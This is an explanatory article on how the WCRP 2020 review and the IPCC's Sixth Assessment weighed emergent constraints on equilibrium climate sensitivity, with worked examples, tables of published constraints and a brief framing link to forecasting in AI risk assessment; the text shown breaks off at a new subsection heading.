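# How the IPCC Sixth Assessment and the WCRP sensitivity review weighed emergent constraints, and what that implies for AI risk assessment

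## Climate sensitivity, emergent constraints and the two assessments

Climate sensitivity is the amount by which the Earth warms when the carbon dioxide (CO2) in its atmosphere doubles. Scientists can't measure it directly, because it describes a hypothetical experiment, so they infer it from the physics of clouds and water vapour, warming since the nineteenth century, ancient climates and computer models. In 2020 and 2021, two teams reviewed all of this evidence but treated one part of it, the emergent constraint, differently. An emergent constraint is a statistical relation across many climate models, which researchers combine with a real observation to narrow a forecast. The 2020 team, working under the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), excluded most of these relations from its main estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses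 climate research for governments, used a selected group of them in its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) of 2021. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence face a similar decision, because many of their forecasts extend a relation that holds across existing AI models to models that nobody has built.

### Sensitivity and the feedback parameter

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the long-term global warming that a doubling of CO2 causes, leaving out slow changes in the ice sheets. Its size follows from an energy budget. Doubled CO2 traps extra energy, written ΔF, of a little under 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet warms, and as it warms it sends more energy back to space, until the extra loss cancels the extra gain. The feedback parameter, λ, is the change in the Earth's net energy intake per degree of warming, and in a stable climate it is negative.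 If ΔT is the warming so far, the imbalance that remains is

ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

and setting ΔN to zero gives the warming at which the process stops:

S = −ΔF/λ

Several processes contribute to λ. Hotter surfaces radiate more, which makes λ strongly negative. Extra water vapour, shrinking snow cover and, on net, changing clouds bring it closer to zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more warming it takes to restore the energy balance. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in λ.

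S stands for effective sensitivity, a practical substitute for ECS. A climate model needs more than a thousand simulated years to reach equilibrium, and few groups run one for that long. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in the WCRP review *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, therefore relied on a shorter experiment. Modellers abruptly quadruple the CO2 in a model, run it for 150 years, and plot the energy imbalance against the warming. They fit a straight line through those points, extend it to zero imbalance, and halve the resulting warming because a quadrupling is two doublings. In the available long simulations, ECS is about 6% higher than S on average, and Sherwood and colleagues put an uncertainty of ±20% on that ratio. The two measures are close enough to compare across the two assessments.

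The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached by the time CO2, rising at 1% a year, has doubled, which takes 70 years. It is always smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. Some researchers prefer TCR as a guide to the coming decades, though Sherwood and colleagues point out that S better predicts how much models warm over the twenty-first century under high emissions.

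The formula for S has an awkward property, which is that λ sits in the denominator. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, the AR6 chapter on the subject, estimated ΔF at 3.93 watts per square metre. From the physics of individual processes alone they put λ at −1.16, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Moving λ in equal steps of 0.40 does very unequal things to S:

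| λ (watts per square metre per °C) | S = 3.93/−λ (°C) |
|---|---|
| −1.96 | 2.0 |
| −1.56 | 2.5 |
| −1.16 | 3.4 |
| −0.76 | 5.2 |
| −0.36 | 10.9 |

The central sensitivity estimate falls by 1.4 °C if λ moves two steps in one direction, but rises by 7.5 °C if λ moves two steps in the other. A symmetrical bell curve for λ therefore produces a lopsided curve for sensitivity, with a long upper tail. When Forster and colleagues did the full calculation, including the uncertainty in ΔF, they got a median of 3.4 °C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.7 °C. A low sensitivity is therefore much easier to rule out than a high one, and evidence that excludes values of λ near zero is very valuable.

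### The range that would not narrow

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney proposed that ECS lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but did not say how probable that range was. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) of 2013 gave the same range with a probability of at least 66%. The Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 had raised the lower end, and AR5 lowered it again because estimates from observed warming had come out low, in one prominent case at around 2.0 °C. Forster and colleagues have since attributed part of those low estimates to the pattern effect, the dependence of λ on where the planet warms as well as how much. The oceans have so far warmed most in regions where the extra heat escapes to space easily.

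Better models did not resolve the uncertainty either. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and solves the equations of motion and heat for each box. Clouds and many other processes are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate rules. Most of these processes have several defensible rules, and groups that choose different ones get different warming from the same CO2. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2021) puts the spread of ECS across contemporary models at 1.5 to 6 °C, which is wider than Charney's range.

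### How an emergent constraint works

A model ensemble is a set of models that run the same experiments. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which involves modelling centres around the world. Its fifth and sixth rounds are called CMIP5 and CMIP6. Other ensembles consist of a single model run with different values for its uncertain settings. Relations are easier to find in these ensembles but are less reliable. In one of them, a cloud feedback correlated closely with sensitivity, but researchers did not find the same correlation across different models.

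The emergent constraint is a way of putting the disagreement between models to use. Researchers look for a quantity X that they can observe today and that varies from model to model in step with some future quantity Y. They fit a relation

Y = f(X) + ε

where ε is the scatter of individual models around the fit. Then they measure X in the real world and read off Y. The relation is "emergent" because it cannot be found in any single model.

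The standard example is the feedback from melting snow. Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and the warming grows. Model estimates of how strong this feedback will be under climate change differ by nearly a factor of three. But a version of it happens every spring, and satellites can measure it. In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu showed that models with a strong springtime feedback also have a strong feedback under climate change. The relation has held up in three generations of CMIP models. The physics gives a reason to believe it apart from the correlation, since melting snow darkens the ground in April the same way it will over a century.

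The arithmetic is simplest to follow in an invented case. Suppose x is some property of tropical clouds that runs from 0.2 to 0.9 across an ensemble, and the fitted line is

S = 1.0 + 4.0x

with the models scattered around it by 0.4 °C (one standard deviation). Before anyone looks at the real sky, the line allows anything from 1.8 to 4.6 °C. Satellites then measure x as 0.50 ± 0.05. The forecast is 1.0 + 4.0 × 0.50 = 3.0 °C. The measurement error, multiplied by the slope, contributes 0.2 °C of uncertainty and the scatter contributes 0.4 °C. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard deviation of the forecast is √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45 °C, and its 90% range is roughly 2.3 to 3.7 °C.

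That is a large gain from one measurement. A better satellite would add little, since halving the measurement error only lowers the standard deviation to 0.41 °C. Most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter among the models, which is a poor guide to how far the real planet might lie from all of them.

### What the 0.45 leaves out

If every model lacks the same process, the whole ensemble can fall along a line that the real climate does not follow. Suppose, still in the invented case, that experts think such a shared error could put the true S off the line by 0.5 °C in either direction (again one standard deviation). The uncertainty of the forecast then rises from 0.45 to 0.67 °C, even though the data are unchanged. Experts have to judge the 0.5 °C because it cannot be calculated from the ensemble.

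Williamson and colleagues give an example of such a gap. Many models underestimate how much rain evaporates from leaves before it reaches the soil, and modellers may compensate by letting plants give off too much water vapour. A constraint that used plant evaporation as its X would then compare a distorted value in the models with the true value in nature, and would carry the error into its forecast. Modelling centres also borrow code from each other, so an ensemble of thirty models can contain far fewer than thirty independent attempts.

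The figure of 0.45 also assumes that researchers had a reason to pick x before seeing how well it correlated. A climate model produces a huge number of variables, while a CMIP ensemble has had perhaps 10 to 40 members. Williamson and colleagues replaced the models with random number generators, each producing 100 variables. That makes 4,950 possible pairs, and in small ensembles a fair share of them correlate strongly although nothing connects them. A researcher who tests 1,000 irrelevant variables against sensitivity at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 to pass, and the best of those will have a small scatter because the researcher searched so many variables.

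One protection is a physical explanation that has been worked out and tested separately. Another is to test the constraint on a new ensemble, and some constraints have failed that test. In 2018, Masahiro Watanabe and colleagues proposed a constraint on how much global rainfall increases per degree of warming, but a later researcher did not find it in CMIP6. Christopher Bretherton and Peter Caldwell suggested a blunter remedy in 2020: multiply the unexplained variance by a factor that the user chooses. In the invented case, doubling that variance widens the forecast's standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.60 °C. The choice of factor is still a judgement, but an explicit one.

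### Who wrote the two assessments

The WCRP review grew out of a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. Its 25 authors wanted to know how likely sensitivity is to lie outside the old 1.5–4.5 °C range, what evidence counts most strongly against very high or very low values, and where more research could reduce the uncertainty. They did many new calculations and published the review in *Reviews of Geophysics* in July 2020, giving a 66% range for S of 2.6 to 3.9 °C.

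AR6 had a different purpose, because the IPCC assesses research for governments. Other chapters of the report relied on the sensitivity chapter for their work on future warming, carbon budgets and sea level. That chapter gave a 66% range for ECS of 2.5 to 4 °C. Government delegates also go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, which for this report they did online from 26 July to 6 August 2021. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, describes how the Saudi Arabian delegation repeatedly challenged wording that lacked a formal expression of uncertainty.

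The two teams overlapped. Piers Forster, who led the AR6 chapter with Trude Storelvmo, was also an author of the WCRP review, as were three of the chapter's ten lead authors: Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe. The chapter also cites the review as evidence. The similarity of the two ranges is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. But the IPCC team almost certainly knew why the WCRP team had been wary of emergent constraints, which makes its decision to treat them differently more interesting.

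### Calibrated words and Bayes's rule

*Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's AR6, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. A likely range has a 66% chance of containing the true value, and a very likely range has a 90% chance, usually with a 5% chance that the value lies above the range and a 5% chance that it lies below.

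Confidence is a separate, non-numerical scale that runs from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. IPCC authors normally state probabilities only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence, and they say so when they make an exception. One exception is AR6's estimate of the cooling effect of aerosols (fine airborne particles, many of them from pollution), which has a 90% range of −2.0 to −0.6 watts per square metre, with medium confidence. An IPCC author who doubts some evidence can therefore widen the range or lower the confidence, and a reader who looks only at the numbers will miss a change in confidence. Lay readers also misinterpret the probability terms. In a survey across 24 countries, they took the IPCC's high-probability statements to mean something less probable than intended, and its low-probability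 statements something more probable, even with the official definitions in front of them.

The WCRP team combined its evidence with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising beliefs. The rule starts with a prior, the probability given to each possible value of the unknown quantity before considering the evidence. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given value were the true one. This differs from the IPCC's "likely", which describes the probability of an outcome. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, the revised belief. A value ends up with little probability if it was implausible to begin with or if it would have made the evidence very surprising. Two sets of evidence can look quite different and still be consistent. If one shows that S is above 3 °C and the other that it is between 0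 and 4 °C, then S is between 3 and 4 °C.

Assessors can multiply in several lines of evidence this way. A line of evidence is a body of evidence that bears on the same quantity by its own route and with largely its own sources of error. Suppose a second emergent constraint also gives 3.0 ± 0.45 °C, but only because it picks up the same cloud process through a different measurement. Multiplying the two as though they were independent shrinks the standard deviation to 0.32 °C, even though the second adds no new information. This problem is hard to avoid because scientists use climate models to help interpret every kind of evidence about sensitivity, including evidence from ancient climates. Sherwood and colleagues warn that a mistake in using the models could reinforce itself from one line to the next.

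## The WCRP review: seventeen emergent constraints kept out of the main calculation

Sherwood and colleagues built their Baseline calculation, the main Bayesian estimate behind the 2.6–3.9 °C range, from three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. They also combined seventeen published emergent constraints on S into a single likelihood, but used it only in a side calculation, not in the Baseline. Steven Sherwood, the review's first author, had proposed three of the seventeen himself in 2014, so the team was hardly hostile to the method.

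### What the seventeen constraints measure

Each constraint relates S to a feature of the present-day climate across models from CMIP5 and its predecessor, CMIP3. The estimates below come from applying the same regression to each constraint.

| Kind of predictor | Number | Example | Central estimates of S (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud | 4 | how much low cloud disappears when the sea surface warms | 3.1–4.1 |
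| Cloud in general | 2 | difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes | about 3.6 |
| Humidity | 6 | how strongly moist air near the surface mixes with drier air above | 3.3–4.1 |
| Rainfall | 1 | a spurious band of rain in the southeastern Pacific | 4.0 |
| Radiation | 1 | net energy entering the Southern Hemisphere | 3.5 |
| Temperature | 2 | size and persistence of year-to-year fluctuations | 2.9–3.2 |
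| Circulation | 1 | southern edge of the tropical overturning winds | 2.8 |

Most of these predictors relate to clouds, as expected, because low clouds in the tropics explain much of the disagreement between models about S. Sherwood's own three are linked to clouds through humidity. A warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, so the same amount of mixing carries more moisture out of the layer where low clouds form, and models that mix strongly today should lose more cloud as they warm. One of the three measures mixing by large-scale winds, another measures mixing by small-scale convection, and the third is the sum of those two, so the list contains fewer than seventeen separate pieces of information.

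The rainfall constraint, which Baijun Tian proposed in 2015, is based on a common error in climate models. They produce too much rain in a band south of the equator, and the size of the error varies with S across models. Tian attributes this to links between rainfall, humidity, clouds and large-scale winds, which is plausible but so broad that it would be hard to prove wrong.

### Two constraints in full

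In 2016 Florent Brient and Tapio Schneider proposed a constraint based on low clouds over tropical oceans. These clouds reflect a lot of sunlight but have little effect on the heat that leaves the planet, so losing them causes warming. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*. Researchers select the driest quarter of the tropical ocean, judged by the humidity several kilometres up. They calculate what share of incoming sunlight the clouds there reflect, remove the seasonal cycle, and fit a line to the remaining variations against sea surface temperature. The slope, in percent of reflectivity per degree, is the predictor. Models whose clouds lose more reflectivity per degree tend to have a higher climate sensitivity. Using satellite data, Brient and Schneider got a most likely sensitivity of about 4.0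 °C and judged values below 2.3 °C very unlikely.

The constraint assumes that clouds respond to a warm year in the same way as to a warmer century. A good argument for this is that low clouds adjust to the ocean and air around them within hours or days. But they also respond to where the warming happens. Between 1980 and 2015 the western tropical Pacific warmed markedly while the eastern tropical Pacific hardly changed, and tropical low cloud increased even though the planet as a whole warmed. A short satellite record could therefore reflect how clouds respond to an unusual pattern of warming.

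Peter Cox and colleagues took a completely different approach in 2018. They used the fluctuations of global temperature from year to year, on the principle that a system's spontaneous fluctuations contain information about how it will respond to a push. Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The simplest version treats the climate as a single body with heat capacity C, which random variations in energy knock away from its average temperature and which λ pulls back:

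C dT/dt = λT + noise

Let q be the strength of the noise. The variance of the temperature is then

σ² = q²/(−2λC)

and the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is

α = exp(λ/C)

with time in years. A climate with λ close to zero therefore has larger fluctuations, and takes longer to return to normal after a warm year. Dividing σ by the square root of −ln α gives

Ψ = σ/√(−ln α) = q/(√2 |λ|)

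The heat capacity, which is hard to know, cancels out. If the models have similar noise and similar forcing, Ψ is proportional to S. Cox and colleagues calculated Ψ from the temperature record and got a central estimate of 2.8 °C for S, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. This central estimate is one of the lowest among the seventeen constraints.

Williamson and colleagues, including Cox, argue that emergent constraints should start from well-founded physical principles, and give this theorem as an example. Doing so would reduce accidental correlations, but the derivation holds only for the single body in the equation. Schlund and colleagues cite later work by James Annan and others, who added a deep ocean to the simple model and found that Ψ was no longer proportional to sensitivity.

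### From seventeen estimates to one likelihood

Some of the original papers gave a probability range for S, others reported only that the more sensitive models matched observations better, and a few made no specific statement about S. To make the results comparable, Sherwood and colleagues fitted a straight line for each of the seventeen constraints, using data compiled by Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*. They then read off S at the observed value of each predictor. The seventeen estimates range from 2.8 to 4.1 °C, with an average of 3.6 °C and a standard deviation of 0.42 °C.

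The agreement looks impressive, but some of it comes from the regression. A fitted line gives

S = S̄ + r (s_S/s_x)(x_obs − x̄)

where S̄ and x̄ are the averages across the models, s_S and s_x are the standard deviations, and r is the correlation. If r is close to zero, the formula returns roughly S̄ whatever the observation is. Seventeen useless predictors would therefore agree with each other very well, because each would return the average of the models. This can't be the whole explanation, since useless predictors would not lean consistently in one direction, and most of the recently proposed constraints imply a fairly high sensitivity. But it does mean that the scatter between the seventeen answers is a poor measure of their error.

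Sherwood and colleagues then repeated the regressions with λ in place of S. The predictors describe today's climate, without any change in CO2, so they have more to do with feedbacks than with the energy that doubled CO2 traps. The seventeen values of λ run from −1.23 to −0.76 watts per square metre per °C, with an average of −1.01 and a standard deviation of only 0.14. Dropping the constraints that had failed earlier tests changes the average by no more than 0.05.

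Changing from S to λ makes the constraints count as evidence for a somewhat higher sensitivity in the review's calculation than they gave directly. An average S of 3.6 °C and an average λ of −1.01 together imply that doubled CO2 traps about 3.6 watts per square metre in the models, but the review's own estimate is 4.00 ± 0.30. Dividing 4.00 by 1.01 gives a sensitivity of nearly 4.0 °C.

The final likelihood is a bell curve centred on −1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.6, more than four times the scatter of the seventeen values. Widening the likelihood like this reduces the influence of the constraints without changing their central value.

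### Reasons for a width of 0.6

Sherwood and colleagues decided that the usual statistical errors, from the fit and the observations, did not cover all the uncertainty, especially for values of λ that no existing model has. Their first reason was that researchers may have tuned their predictors, knowingly or not. Someone who proposes a constraint has to choose a region, season, altitude and period of years, and can easily settle on the combination that correlates best with S in the available models.

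Another is that each constraint looks at one property of the models and takes everything else that affects λ to be complete and unbiased. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, reach a similar conclusion from the statistical side. They argue that the usual methods need strong assumptions that are hard to defend, and that these methods therefore understate the uncertainty. (This is Daniel Williamson, not the Mark Williamson who led the 2021 review of emergent constraints.)

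The last reason is that hardly anyone had verified the proposed mechanisms. λ is the sum of many feedbacks, so even a predictor that tracks one of them is only indirectly connected to the total. Caldwell and colleagues had found a way to check the mechanisms. Because S depends on the forcing and a sum of feedbacks, they could split the correlation between a predictor and S into contributions from each feedback and region. If a constraint is supposed to work through tropical low clouds, most of its correlation should come from them.

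They applied this test to 19 published constraints. The proposed explanation held up for four, all of which gave fairly high sensitivities. Six others looked doubtful because their correlation came mainly from unexpected places or disappeared in a different ensemble. Another six had no explanation specific enough to test. Even in the best cases, several feedbacks contributed to the correlation.

Caldwell and colleagues could also test the five oldest constraints on newer models, because these constraints were published before the CMIP5 results were available. Four of the five had no skill in CMIP5. One of the four used the difference between summer and winter temperatures, on the theory that a planet with large seasonal swings will also respond strongly to CO2. Its correlation with S was +0.4 in an early ensemble of 17 models, −0.36 in 12 CMIP3 models and +0.35 in 27 CMIP5 models. Another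 used the energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere, and its correlation fell to almost zero. Evgeny Volodin's constraint, which used the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes, kept its skill. But Caldwell and colleagues called its logic dubious, because that difference depends on winds as well as temperature.

All five are among the seventeen in the WCRP review. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that every constraint contains at least some information about S, and expressed their doubts through the width. They made it about 40% larger than the 0.44 they had given the process evidence, which estimates λ from the physics of individual feedbacks. They chose the 40% by judgement rather than deriving it, because they considered emergent constraints less rigorous than working through the feedbacks one by one.

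### What the discount does

The process evidence alone gives λ = −1.30 ± 0.44. Two independent bell curves combine in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. The precision of the process evidence is 1/0.44², or 5.2. For the constraints it is 2.8 at a width of 0.6, but 51 at a width of 0.14. Combining the two at the wider setting gives

λ = (5.2 × −1.30 + 2.8 × −1.01)/(5.2 + 2.8) = −1.20

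with a standard deviation of 1/√8.0, or 0.35. The table gives the results for S, with the review's forcing of 4.00 ± 0.30.

| Evidence | λ | Central S (°C) | 66% range of S (°C) | Chance that S is below 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process evidence alone | −1.30 ± 0.44 | 3.1 | 2.3–4.6 | 47% |
| With the constraints at width 0.6 | −1.20 ± 0.35 | 3.3 | 2.6–4.7 | 36% |
| With the constraints at width 0.14 | −1.04 ± 0.13 | 3.9 | 3.4–4.5 | 4% |

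At a width of 0.14, the constraints would make up 91% of the total precision and almost entirely replace what scientists had learned about individual feedbacks. The probability of a sensitivity below 3 °C would fall from about 50% on the process evidence to 4%. At a width of 0.6, the constraints make up about a third of the precision.

Even at 0.6, the constraints are fairly strong evidence against a low sensitivity. Relative to its peak, the likelihood is about 0.26 at S = 2 °C and 0.02 at 1.5 °C. But it is still 0.85 at 6 °C and 0.60 at 10 °C, because high sensitivities all fall in a narrow band of λ, between about −0.7 and zero. This is why the upper end of the range in the second row is no lower than in the first.

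Sherwood and colleagues ran the corresponding test on their full calculation, with all three lines of evidence. Adding the constraints at width 0.6 moved the 66% range from 2.6–3.9 °C to 2.7–4.0 °C and the 90% range from 2.3–4.7 °C to 2.4–4.8 °C. The median rose from 3.1 to 3.2 °C. They treated the constraints as fully independent of all other evidence to see the largest effect they could have at that width. By comparison, removing the historical warming evidence moves the 66% range to 2.3–3.7 °C.

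Leaving the constraints out changed the answer by about 0.1 °C, but the choice of width mattered far more. If we approximate the Baseline by a bell curve in λ with a centre of −1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27, adding the constraints at width 0.6 reproduces the 2.7–4.0 °C range from the review's own test. Adding them at width 0.14 gives a median of about 3.7 °C and a 66% range of roughly 3.4 to 4.2 °C.

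### Why the review left them out anyway

Sherwood and colleagues left the constraints out, even though including them would have had only a small effect, because they had three objections. Many of the constraints had not passed a test on another ensemble or had no confirmed mechanism, so it was difficult to know how much confidence to place in them. The likelihood was ad hoc, since there was no established way to combine constraints that might depend on each other. It was also unclear how far the constraints were independent of the process evidence.

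The last and most concrete objection is that both approaches rely on the same climate models and share some observations. To estimate the feedback from tropical low clouds, the review used satellite studies including Brient and Schneider's and one by Zhai and colleagues that is also among the seventeen. Multiplying in the constraints would have counted some of this evidence twice. The IPCC later dealt with the same overlap by excluding cloud-based constraints from its separate line of evidence.

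Other arguments favor independence. The two methods are very different, and some of the seventeen predictors play no part in the process evidence. All seventeen values of λ are also closer to zero than the process estimate of −1.30, which suggests that the constraints add some information. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainties, and a process missing from either approach could produce it. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that the two lines of evidence were neither wholly dependent nor likely to be wholly independent.

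The CMIP6 models provided a much larger test, and the results mostly support the review's caution. In December 2020, five months after the review appeared, Schlund and colleagues, who included Sherwood, applied 11 of the published constraints to CMIP6. Eight of the 11 had been statistically significant at the 5% level in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. The 66% ranges for sensitivity were 51% wider on average, and the best estimates were 12% higher. Brient and Schneider's predictor explained 38% of the variation in sensitivity in CMIP5 but only 12% in CMIP6. For Cox's predictor, the share fell from 31% to 1%, despite the theorem behind it, and the slope of one humidity constraint changed sign. The constraint from Zhai and colleagues became stronger, explaining 62% of the variation in CMIP6. It had explained 38% in the CMIP5 models from the original paper, but 5% once Schlund and colleagues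 added 11 more. Five significant results out of 11 is still far more than chance would produce, so the constraints contain some information. Part of the decline may be due to changes in the models, since the CMIP6 models with high sensitivity differ from the others partly in their clouds over the Southern Ocean, whereas most of the constraints target clouds in the tropics and subtropics.

### Where the review did use relations of this kind

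Schlund and colleagues recommend treating a constraint that works through a particular process as a constraint on that process, not on sensitivity as a whole. The WCRP review had already done something close to this. Its process evidence includes several relations between short-term variations and long-term feedbacks, each applying to a single feedback.

For tropical low clouds, the review started from satellite measurements of how the clouds respond to local conditions such as sea surface temperature. In climate models these responses are similar from year to year and over a century, so researchers can combine the measured responses with the models' forecasts of how local conditions will change. This gave a feedback of 0.25 ± 0.11 watts per square metre per °C. Sherwood and colleagues widened the uncertainty to ± 0.16 because they had doubts about applying present-day observations and detailed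 cloud simulations directly to climate change. This discount is also a judgement, but it widens the uncertainty by less than half.

Much can go wrong with an emergent constraint even when its target is narrow, as with the feedback from high-latitude clouds. As the air warms, these clouds may become more opaque and reflect more sunlight, and across the models their present-day response to temperature closely matches their long-term response. Two teams measured the present-day response with the same satellite observations. Scaled to the whole globe by the review, one team's estimate was +0.07 and the other's was −0.06. The results probably differed because the teams had analysed different types of cloud and used different predictors. The review adopted an estimate of 0.00 ± 0.10. It also cited the springtime snow constraint to support its estimate of the snow and ice feedback, but doubled the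 statistical uncertainty there because of known faults in the models.

The review discussed constraints from past climates separately. Some researchers use the warming since the 1970s to constrain S, arguing that pollution's overall cooling effect has changed relatively little since then. Sherwood and colleagues objected that the models could be wrong about the pollution, and that the pattern effect could be large over such a short period. For their historical evidence, they instead used a simple energy budget for the whole period since the nineteenth century. For the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, studies had found at best a weak relation between a model's cooling and its sensitivity. Models differ in how they simulate the effects of the huge ice sheets of the time, and those effects have little to do with future warming. The review therefore estimated S from the temperatures and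 forcings of that period.

### The case for combining them formally

The objection that no established method existed was already becoming outdated. Bretherton and Caldwell published one in 2020, and Sherwood and colleagues cite it as a first attempt. The method fits a joint bell curve to sensitivity and all the predictors across the ensemble. One version accounts for correlations between predictors, which avoids double counting, but it can break down when predictors are too closely related. The other assumes that the predictors are related only through sensitivity, which makes it more stable when there are few models. Both allow for the small number of models and for errors in the observations, and can include the multiplier on the unexplained variance to correct for overconfidence.

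Bretherton and Caldwell applied the method to 11 constraints. It gave a sensitivity of 4.1 ± 0.8 °C (two standard deviations) with no correction for overconfidence, and 4.0 ± 1.3 °C with a large correction. On these figures, the constraints are strong evidence for a sensitivity above the WCRP review's median of 3.1 °C, and leaving them out discards useful information.

But the correction they call large is small by the review's standards. Near 4 °C, a standard deviation of 0.65 °C in S corresponds to about 0.16 in λ, roughly a quarter of the review's 0.6. Bretherton was an author of both papers, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a split between hostile schools. The formal method solves the problem of dependence between constraints, but it doesn't show whether they overlap with the process evidence or how far the real climate might lie from every model in the ensemble.

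The CMIP6 test gives a rough idea of a defensible width. In that ensemble, the average 66% range for a single constraint was about 1.1 °C on either side of the best estimate, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 in λ. Combining several constraints would reduce this figure if they were partly independent. An assessor who uses 0.6 therefore assumes that errors common to all the models, or shared with the other evidence, are at least as important as errors a new ensemble can reveal.

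## The IPCC's equilibrium sensitivity range: emergent constraints as a fourth line of evidence

AR6 made emergent constraints a separate line of evidence, alongside individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. None of the seven studies that Forster and colleagues used was among the seventeen constraints in the likelihood that the WCRP team had left out. Five of the seven rely on warming since the 1970s or on ancient temperatures. The WCRP team had objected to both kinds of temperature evidence, though the two teams agreed about clouds.

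### Global constraints and process constraints

Forster and colleagues sorted the published constraints into two classes. Global constraints use an observation that covers all or nearly all of the planet, such as its surface temperature or the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Process constraints use a single phenomenon, usually the behaviour of low clouds, or a known error in how models simulate the present climate. Only global constraints counted towards the fourth line of evidence.

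ECS is the result of all the feedbacks together. When the whole planet warms or cools, every feedback that operates on that timescale contributes, including any that scientists have overlooked. A measurement of low clouds contains information about only one of them, so a constraint that goes from low clouds to ECS has to take the rest from the models. For example, such a constraint might imply a λ of −1.0, which with AR6's forcing means a sensitivity of 3.9 °C. But if every model lacks a cooling feedback of 0.2 watts per square metre per °C, the true λ is −1.2 and the true sensitivity is 3.3 °C, an error that better measurements of low clouds would not reveal.

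Forster and colleagues considered two possible model errors, either of which could bias all the low-cloud constraints in the same direction. The spreading tops of tropical storm clouds may shrink as the climate warms and let more heat escape. If models miss this, they are too sensitive. Models may also exaggerate the cooling effect of clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, which reflect more sunlight as the ice turns to liquid. That error would make them not sensitive enough. The low-cloud constraints have high central estimates, 3.5 to 4 °C, and many leave little room for values below 3 °C. The IPCC team concluded from them only that low clouds amplify warming, which agreed with its process evidence.

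A constraint based on one part of the climate can fail, and CMIP6 may provide an example. The blog post *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (2020) suggested that a predictor based on subtropical clouds would miss the new models whose sensitivity comes from the Southern Ocean, and that a Southern Ocean predictor would miss models whose sensitivity comes from subtropical clouds.

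The other process constraints had weaker support. Those based on the tropical circulation gave conflicting results. Those based on seasonal or regional patterns of temperature and radiation agreed better, at 3.3 to 3.7 °C, but Forster and colleagues considered them unreliable because it is unclear how a model's errors in today's climate relate to the sum of its long-term feedbacks.

### The seven studies

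Among the admitted studies, Diego Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Thorsten Mauritsen related ECS to global warming since the 1970s, as did Femke Nijsse and colleagues. Frida Bender and colleagues used the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Andrew Dessler and Piers Forster compared monthly variations in the energy leaving the planet with the temperature several kilometres up. The other three studies, by Julia Hargreaves and colleagues, Hargreaves and James Annan, and Martin Renoult and colleagues, used ancient sea temperatures in the tropics. PMIP and PlioMIP in the table are ensembles of models that simulate past climates.

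| Study | Observation | Models | Best estimate of ECS (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, 2010 | Response to the Pinatubo eruption | CMIP3 | 2.4 | 1.7–4.1 (90%) |
| Dessler and Forster, 2018 | Monthly variations in the energy budget | CMIP5 | 3.3 | 2.4–4.5 (66%) |
| Hargreaves and colleagues, 2012 | Tropical seas in the last ice age | PMIP2 | 2.5 | 1.3–4.2 (90%) |
| Hargreaves and Annan, 2016 | Tropical seas in the Pliocene | PlioMIP | none given | 1.9–3.7 (90%) |
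| Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen, 2019 | Warming since the 1970s | CMIP5 | 2.83 | 1.72–4.12 (90%) |
| Nijsse and colleagues, 2020 | Warming since the 1970s | CMIP6 | 2.6 | 1.5–4.0 (90%) |
| Renoult and colleagues, 2020 | Tropical seas in the last ice age and the Pliocene | Three PMIP and two PlioMIP ensembles | 2.5 | 0.8–4.0 (90%) |

Forster and colleagues summarised the best estimates as 2.4 to 3.3 °C. Five of the six are between 2.4 and 2.8 °C, and the sixth, from Dessler and Forster, is 3.3 °C. Their study is also a borderline member of the class. Snow and ice hardly respond from one month to the next, so they had to assume that the models have the snow and ice feedback right, much as a low-cloud constraint relies on models for the feedbacks it leaves out. If the IPCC team had classed the study as a process constraint, the top of the central range would have been 2.8 °C.

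The choice of class therefore determined whether emergent constraints suggested a higher or lower sensitivity. The seventeen in the WCRP review average 3.6 °C, well above that review's median of 3.1 °C, while most of AR6's seven are below 3 °C. The IPCC team had reason to think some of the seven were too low. It judged that natural variability had more likely than not biased the estimates from post-1970s warming downwards. Estimates from periods with large eruptions also tend to be low because of the pattern effect. The Pinatubo estimate rises from 2.4 to 2.7 °C when researchers allow for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

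### The temperature constraint that AR6 declined to use

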